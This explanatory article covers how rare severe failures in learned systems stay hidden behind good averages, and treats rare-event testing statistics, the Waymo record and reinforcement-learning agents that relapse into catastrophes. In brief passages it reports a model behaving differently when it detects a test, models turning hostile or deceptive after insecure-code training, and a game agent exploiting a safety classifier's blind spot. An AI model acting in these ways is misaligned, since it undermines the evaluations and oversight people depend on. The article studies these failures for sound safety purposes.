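# Rare severe failures that remain after a learned system's average performance has levelled off

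## How a good average can hide a rare severe failure

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Examples include game-playing agents, robot controllers, self-driving software and the language models behind chatbots. Developers mostly judge such systems by averages, such as the mean score in a game or the share of questions answered correctly. An average is a good summary when all outcomes lie within a narrow range, but a poor one when some kind of failure is so severe that a single instance outweighs a great many successes, and so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably not include it.

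### The vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course on the subject, gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, whereas a stochastic policy draws its action at random from a set of probabilities. An episode is one run at the task from a starting state to the end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

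Training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected return, which is the return averaged over every source of chance. Researchers follow progress on a learning curve, a plot of average return against the amount of training, which typically climbs and then flattens. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments in training. Training a language model also optimises an average. One use is one answer to one prompt, and a loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. Training minimises the expected loss, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes.

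The failure probability is the chance that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a specified failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) could specify both the distribution and the failure exactly because they worked in simulation. They drew track shapes and starting poses from fixed random distributions, and counted a failure when the simulated car hit a wall or the simulated humanoid fell. For a language model, somebody has to choose the distribution and the definition of failure. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), changing the distribution of prompts changes the quantity being measured, so a model has no failure rate independent of that distribution. The probability also depends on the definition of failure, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated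 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recomputes its probabilities under several definitions.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's ordinary episodes score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but once in 10,000 episodes the agent fails and scores 0. These failures lower the true mean by 0.01, to 99.99.

An evaluator who runs 1,000 test episodes obtains a mean with a standard error (the typical gap between a sample mean and the true one) of about 5/√1,000, or 0.16, which is sixteen times the 0.01 by which the failure lowers the true mean. The test will most likely contain no failures, since 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.905. A single failure would lower the test mean by 0.1, still less than one standard error. For a drop of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about a million episodes, which would include around a hundred failures. Counting failures is therefore a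 far better use of the episodes than tracking the mean, though ruling a failure out also takes a large number of episodes.

The score of 0 was a bookkeeping choice. Let the failure cost a million points instead, and the expected return falls to roughly zero, yet nine tests in ten would still report a mean close to 100. Uesato and colleagues make the point with a car. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, then a crash probability above one in 100 million per mile makes the car worse than no car. They trace the trouble to a standard guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality, under which a sample mean lies within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, once the number of trials n reaches

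n ≥ a² log(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Here a is the range of possible losses. The number of trips needed grows with a², so a loss 10^8 times larger than usual requires 10^16 times as many trips. Other inequalities give different numbers, but they think any method that relies only on uninformed random sampling will have much the same difficulty.

The rarity of failures also makes training harder. A training algorithm uses a batch of episodes to estimate the direction in which to move the parameters (the gradient), then takes a small step. With 1,000 episodes to a batch, about nine batches in ten contain no failure and so offer no direct evidence on how to avoid one. In the remaining batch, a single failed episode is mixed with about 999 others, whose ordinary variation also moves the parameters.

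Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, state this as a theorem. They divide the data into normal events and rare critical ones, and assume that the normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They then compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that keeps only the critical samples' contributions. The two agree on average, but the usual estimate has at least 1/p times the variance, where p is the probability of a critical event. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes, that is a factor of 10,000. The exact factor also requires that the size of a sample's gradient be unrelated to whether the sample is critical, which Liu and Feng expect to hold mainly early in training. A failure with an enormous penalty would violate this assumption. Weaker assumptions are enough for their qualitative conclusion that a system produces fewer failures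 as it becomes safer, and so provides a weaker signal for removing those that remain.

### Three meanings of "rare"

Let f(x) be the chance of failure on an input x, which may be a starting state or a prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that x comes up. The overall failure probability is the weighted average Σ p(x) f(x), which can be the same for very different systems. One system fails every time on one input in 10,000 and never on the others. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any input. An agent still in training might never fail at 99 of its 100 checkpoints and fail in one episode out of 100 at the other, which also averages to one failure in 10,000 episodes.

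A good average can hide failures that occur only on rare inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) built school mathematics problems from templates, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 variants of each. On one template, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model run at its low reasoning setting, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers had each model answer every problem many times and took the majority answer, which filters out occasional errors. The remaining errors were consistent, and they clustered more tightly as the number of votes increased. Rerunning a fixed test set cannot reveal failures on inputs it doesn't contain. Near-perfect scores can also hide differences between models. On one template, two models both exceeded 99.9% accuracy, but one had an error rate of 0.0614%, more than twice the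 other's 0.0254%.

Rare outputs arise because language models normally sample their answers, drawing each piece of text from a set of probabilities. The same prompt can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs as separate axes of safety. They estimate a per-query failure probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next piece of text. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request from the same model, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

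The probability of failure can also change after the learning curve has flattened, because each training update still alters the parameters. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the video game Pong and made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action still varied between 10^-9 and 0.3. The agent attempted forbidden actions at a rate of 0.012 per episode in normal training and 0.003 with learning switched off. The attempts stopped when the agent also always took its most probable action instead of choosing randomly according to its action probabilities.

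Other studies find similar variation behind steady scores. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) applied many alternative updates to each trained walking agent and measured the return after every update. On the Walker2D task, under a standard training algorithm, the returns had a standard deviation of about 800 points. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the final version of one language model solved 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems, although 89.6% had been solved by at least one of its checkpoints. They always used the model's most likely next token, so random sampling does not explain the difference.

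In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models to write insecure code and checked for hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 acquired 93.3% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, and its other answers got worse only after that. The effect was consistent in just two of the twelve open models tested. Neither language-model study concerns events as rare as one in 10,000, so they bear on the weaker claim that a score can hold steady or improve while particular behaviours get worse.

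A developer can stop these changes by freezing one checkpoint and releasing it, but still has to choose which one. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints of their humanoid agent and found that the failure probability did not fall steadily over training, so the last checkpoint was not a safe default. They attribute this to the shortage of signal described above, because failures hardly ever occurred during training and so training did little to remove them.

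### The arithmetic of scale

If a system receives n uses and each fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np. The chance of at least one failure is 1-(1-p)^n, provided that the uses are independent. For a failure probability of one in a million:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
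| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The two columns nearly match at the top and diverge further down. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate the daily chance of at least one harmful output by np, the number of queries times the probability for each, which gives 1. This approximation is accurate only when np is small. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but about 37% of days would have none. Over a week, the chance of at least one rises to 99.9%. In this sense, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes large-scale use as turning improbable events into eventual certainties.

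A small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in the number of errors. Over a million queries, a system with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors, and one with 99.999% accuracy makes 10. Either system would probably get a perfect score on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge that decides whether an output is a failure. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would get at least one false alarm over 10,000 answers each. Measuring very low failure rates therefore requires a very accurate judge.

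Failures may not be independent, either. Suppose a deterministic system's million uses consist of 10,000 different inputs, each repeated 100 times. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of seeing any drops to about 1%, because a bad input fails all 100 times.

### Importance sampling

Naive sampling means running the system on random draws from the distribution of uses and counting the failures. When failures are rare nearly all of that effort goes on successes. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, in which failures are commoner, and corrects for the change. It rests on one identity:

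Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)

The left side is the failure probability. The right side has the same value because q(x) cancels, but it lets an evaluator estimate that probability by drawing inputs from q and multiplying each observed failure by the weight p(x)/q(x). This weight is how often the input occurs in reality divided by how often the evaluator draws it, so a failure on an input drawn a thousand times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure.

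Suppose a system always fails on a kind of input that normally appears once in 10,000, and an evaluator can arrange to draw such inputs one time in ten. A run of 1,000 draws then yields about 100 failures. To correct for the oversampling, each failure gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/10), or 1/1,000. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 draws recovers the true failure rate of one in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 inputs at their normal frequency would usually find no failures.

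The x in the identity can be anything whose sampling distribution the evaluator can change. Uesato and colleagues used the starting condition of an episode, and Kim and colleagues used the numbers and names in a problem. Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and used the answer as x, drawing it from an altered copy of the model that gave harmful answers more often.

The method requires q to give some probability to every input on which the system can fail under p. If q leaves out a class of failures, the estimate omits them and nothing in the result shows the omission. If q gives them too little probability, the estimate is still correct on average but varies widely between runs. Most runs miss those failures and come out too low, while an occasional run draws one with a very large weight and comes out far too high.

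## How many trials without a failure rule it out

A long enough run of trials without a failure can rule out any failure probability above a chosen threshold, but no run can prove that failure is impossible. Ruling out smaller probabilities takes longer runs, so evaluators of very safe systems soon reach a point where they can't run enough trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1-p)^n. If p were large, a long run of successes would be a remarkable coincidence, so an evaluator who sees such a run can reject large values of p. By convention, evaluators reject every value that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves

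(1-p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1-p) = -2.996. For small p, ln(1-p) is almost equal to -p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety analysis, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. Drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. If a side effect never appears among 300 patients, the limit is 1 in 100 however rare the side effect really is, so anyone who reads the limit as an estimate will overestimate the risk of some side effects.

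The 95% means that if p were 3/n or more, at least 95% of such tests would turn up a failure. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what we believed about p before the test.

The rule extends to tests with a few failures. The evaluator finds the failure probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. This gives p ≈ 4.7/n for one failure and p ≈ 6.3/n for two. The table shows how many trials each case requires.

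| Failure probability to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million |
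| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

These figures assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance. If an evaluator plans 3 million trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million, a system that fails exactly once in a million uses has two opportunities to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A system that only just meets its requirement will nearly always fail the test. To have an even chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure, a system needs a failure probability of about one in 4.3 million. For a 95% chance, it needs about one in 58 million. Developers therefore have to either make the system much more reliable than required or run a longer test that tolerates some failures.

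### Bounding a probability and measuring it

An upper bound on p does not determine how far below the bound p lies. After n trials without a failure, p could be 0 or just under 3/n. Two systems could both pass 3 million trials even if one fails a thousand times as often as the other.

Measuring the failure probability p requires observing some failures. When failures are rare and independent, a count of x failures has a standard error of about √x, so the relative standard error is about 1/√x. Getting this down to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that means about 100 million trials, or 33 times as many as the rule of three requires. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% takes about 384 failures.

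### The 1993 argument about life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft well before they faced it in learned systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most often quoted requirement for critical computers in civil airliners was fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. They did not think this excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft would carry several critical systems.

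Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. A failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission implies an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. On average, one copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years before the first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. The rule of three would require three times as much total running time, with no failures.

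Butler and Finelli then considered a possible shortcut, a reliability growth model, which uses the failure rates seen as programmers remove successive bugs to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the rate that a flight-control system would need, 2.78 × 10^-15 per input at ten inputs a second. The model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. Across the six programs in the data, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

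Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less.

The time needed for testing depends on how long each test takes as well as how rare the failure is. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested against the same requirement in only 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought real-time systems were unlikely to benefit, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and the tester must also check every answer. Software that handles separate requests, with many copies running in parallel,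 can more easily reach the required number of trials, provided that somebody can judge the outputs.

### What prior evidence can add

Evaluators rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them include what they know by treating p as uncertain and giving it a prior distribution, which the test results then update. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

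p^(a-1) (1-p)^(b-1).

A run of n successes multiplies the Beta prior density by (1-p)^n. The posterior is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, so raising b by one has the same effect as one more success seen before the test.

With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally plausible at the start. The updated distribution puts 95% of its weight below about 3/n, which reproduces the rule of three. Another common prior that assumes little, a = b = 1/2, gives more weight to very small and very large values and lowers the bound to about 1.9/n. A confident prior has a much greater effect. With a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, the evaluator starts with a bound of three in a million, and 1,000 successful trials lower it by only 0.1%, so the final bound comes almost entirely from the prior.

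Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for a system that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for an equally long period without failing. Claiming a median time to failure of 10^9 hours would therefore take 10^9 hours of failure-free running. In one solution to their equations, an observer who claims a median of 10^6 hours after a test of only 1,000 hours must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of lasting 10^6 hours.

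Such confidence could come from experience with similar products. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the evaluator began with no knowledge of its success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes leave about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target, assuming it resembles the others. Running several independently written versions helps less than one might hope, because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the rest. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but nowhere near the 10^-9 level.

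Regulators adapted in different ways. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Aviation guidance set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the later international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

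A complete prior is hard to defend when nobody has seen the system fail. Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed an alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, and applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The evaluator states only partial knowledge, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-3, an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim under test.

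For a failure-free test, the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the claim is that p does not exceed a limit L, and the evaluator starts with confidence θ that p is at most some smaller value g. The least favourable prior puts weight θ exactly at g and the remaining 1-θ just above L, where a system that violates the claim has its best chance of a clean run. The confidence in the claim after n successes is then

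θ(1-g)^n / [θ(1-g)^n + (1-θ)(1-L)^n].

Take L as one in a million and g as one in 10 million. The number of failure-free trials required for 95% confidence is:

| Prior confidence that p is at most 1 in 10 million | Trials required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 3 million trials, so the conservative method saves trials only for an evaluator who is already fairly confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that high prior confidence could make the amount of testing needed for driverless cars feasible. The difficult part is then justifying the 80% or 90% confidence. That confidence must also apply to a bound g that is stricter than the limit L. If g equals L, the formula returns θ for every n, so in the worst case testing adds no confidence.

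### The driving record

In 2013, with human drivers, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial and calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a comparable rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

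They asked two further questions, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
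| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row would give the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement if it is real. Demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports on its safety page that it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The total at the end of March was about 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) covered the release of the June figures in September.

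Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply these approximate counts:

| Most serious outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

The first two rows contain enough crashes to measure a rate. A count of 183 has a relative standard error of about 7%, which is small compared with a gap of more than five to one. Waymo raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would still be nearly four times Waymo's. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06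 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Three serious crashes are too few to measure the rate but enough to put an upper limit on it. The multiplier for three failures is 7.8, which gives an upper limit of about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. If the benchmark is sound, the combined record therefore shows a lower rate of serious crashes than that of human drivers.

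The results for individual cities are less clear. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash give an upper limit of 0.045 per million miles, well below the benchmark of 0.15. Austin's limit of 0.14 is only slightly below its benchmark of 0.17. In Atlanta, where the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles, the limit of 0.35 is above the benchmark of 0.22, so a fleet no safer than the city's human drivers could easily have had no serious crashes over the same distance.

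Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it reports them only in combination with other injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is below the human one. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. If the fleet's true death rate were half the human one, showing that it was lower would take about 1.1 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or four more years at the 2026 pace. Measuring a rate close to the human one to within 20% would take about four decades. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

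### When the trials differ from use

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND argument. Strigini considers its conclusion right when the only evidence is distance driven without an accident, provided the car and the way people use it stay the same. In real programmes one or both often change, and other assumptions can fail too.

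Trials may not be independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use two unknowns, the usual failure probability and the chance λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. When λ is high, failures cluster between long stretches without any, and an evaluator may have tested during one of those stretches. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is approximately 3/(n(1-λ)). If λ is 0.9, clusters average ten failures, and the evaluator needs ten times as many trials to reach the same bound as with independent trials.

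Changing the system also resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. If a failure appears after 2 million trials and the developer repairs the fault, those trials tested only the old version, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. The same applies to retraining, which can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it.

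Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. If a single release lasted one quarter and covered 50 million miles with no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The same distance would be ample for assessing its rate of serious injuries. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment to approve each release and uses the road record to check that process afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that count earlier driving in favour of a new version, assuming the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which a small fleet drives first and expands as its safe miles accumulate.

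Finally, the trials may not resemble real use, and even importance sampling cannot make up for inputs that the test left out. If the test omits a kind of input that occurs in one use in 1,000, the system might fail on every such use, and no number of other trials can bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Waymo's cities have little snow, so its record there cannot be used to estimate how often it would fail in a blizzard. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even trials with the same prompts as real use might not be representative.

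### Errors by the judge

Every count so far depends on somebody noticing each failure. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed.

Suppose the judge catches a share s of failures, regardless of the input, and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a trial produces a recorded failure is then sp. A test with no recorded failures bounds sp by 3/n, so the bound on the failure probability itself is

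p ≤ 3/(ns).

A judge that catches half of all failures doubles the bound, and one that catches a tenth makes it ten times larger. The evaluator can estimate s by testing the judge on known failures, but this estimate is also uncertain. If the judge catches all 30 of 30 known failures, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to 10%. An average s can also hide a kind of failure that the judge never detects, for which s is zero and running more trials does not help.

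Waymo's count of serious crashes is open to such errors. The company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown when it cannot obtain the report. Only three cases are confirmed, so a few of the unknown ones could double the total if they were serious. Even if the count had missed half of all serious crashes, the upper limit on the rate would be about 0.06 per million miles, still well below the human benchmark.

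False alarms inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000. A million trials will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure, so the measured rate will be roughly 1,000 times too high. The evaluator will almost never see a run with no flagged failures, which the rule of three requires. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms does not solve this, because the actual number varies between such tests with a standard deviation of about 32. To detect one extra failure per million at two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 4 billion trials and would have to know the false-alarm rate to better than one part in 1,000.

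A second, more careful judge can make the task manageable by reviewing only the outputs that the first one flagged. In this example, about 1,000 reviews would be enough to find the real failure among a million outputs, if the first judge had flagged it. The second judge will also make mistakes. If the first catches 90% of failures and the second confirms 90% of those, together they catch 81%, which is the figure to use in the formula.

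## Reinforcement-learning agents that kept failing after mastering the task, from 2016

A count of trials describes one fixed policy, but each update during learning changes the policy slightly. From 2016, researchers reported agents whose updates kept bringing back failures that earlier training had removed.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied the problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the total reward that will follow each action available to the agent. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It stores recent experience in a replay buffer, trains on random samples from it, and discards the oldest experience to make room for new.

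### The hill and the fear model

The simplest test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each step moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and gives a reward equal to the position. Higher positions therefore give more reward, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. Moving left above some threshold and right below it solves the task. The DQN soon found a good policy and stopped falling. With further training it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player from the starting area over the edge in roughly 25 to 75 steps.

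The result was similar on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was another network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. It then trains the fear model on equal numbers from each. Catastrophes are few enough for the danger buffer to keep them all, so the fear model does not lose its examples as the agent improves. Leaving out discounting, the DQN trains towards the target

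r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the best action's value there, and F(s′) is the fear model's output. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty.

With a fear radius of 5 and λ at 40, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. The agent with the fear model also far outperformed the plain DQN in Cart-Pole. Results were less consistent on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with the fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives than the plain DQN. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, it learned to score, while the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but lost lives about as often, perhaps because it had learned to trade lives for points.

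Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous state with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 40, this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/40.

Replaying the stored catastrophes more often, a more direct remedy for forgetting, did no better than the plain DQN. The fear model may do better because it gives an earlier signal. In Cart-Pole, a short fear radius worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the model's output rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. On the successful runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. A wider radius extends the penalty to near misses, which are more common than failures and so less likely to disappear from the replay buffer.

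### The Pong test

In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours as agents trained on Pong, Space Invaders or Road Runner. The person replaced each forbidden action with a safe one and penalised the agent for attempting it. A classifier trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, then took over permanently. With the Blocker overseeing them, agents mastered Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

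A person blocked a comparison agent's forbidden actions only at first. Afterwards the agent could take them, but it received a penalty each time. In Pong the penalty was 46 points larger than the best return, so no gain elsewhere could make up for it. The agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the three games. Space Invaders is the weakest of these cases, because the algorithm clipped every reward to plus or minus 1, so the penalty could not outweigh an episode's gains.

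To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues went back to the Pong agent with the Blocker and counted its attempts at forbidden actions. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled from its action probabilities or always took the most probable action.

| Attempts per episode (standard error) | Learning on | Learning rate set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
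| Most probable action only | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

With learning on, removing the random draws raised the number of attempts more than sixfold, though it should have lowered the number if the draws had caused them. The rate fell only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was zero. One possible reason for the rise is that an agent with random draws occasionally tries a forbidden action while its probability is still small, and the penalty pushes the probability back down. An agent that always takes its most probable action gets no such correction until the forbidden action becomes the most probable one, and it then takes that action every time. The peak of 0.3 in the trained network is consistent with this explanation, since 0.3 can be the highest of several probabilities.

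Freezing is not always safe, despite the zero in the table, because an agent frozen when the probability was 0.3 would have kept making attempts.

Some late failures come from new learning rather than forgetting. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could repeat a high-scoring part of the level by dying in the top right corner, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

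### The forgetting cycle

Both papers attribute these failures to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from data it is no longer trained on. All states share the network's parameters, so training on common states also alters the estimates for rare ones. An agent that stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state would not have this problem, because changing one entry does not affect the others.

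At the start of the cycle, the agent fails often enough that its training data include failures, and it learns from them to avoid danger. Once it succeeds consistently, the new data contain no failures, and the old ones leave the memory or shrink to a negligible share of it. Updates from ordinary play keep changing the shared parameters, so the estimates for dangerous states drift, with no data to correct them. Eventually a dangerous action has the highest estimate again, the agent fails, and it learns from the new failures to avoid the danger again. In Adventure Seeker, the drift is especially likely to go the wrong way because the reward rises steadily up to the edge.

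A deliberately simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose the memory holds B episodes, each of which failed with probability p. It then contains Bp failures on average, and it contains none with probability (1-p)^B, or about e^(-Bp). For a memory of 1,000 episodes:

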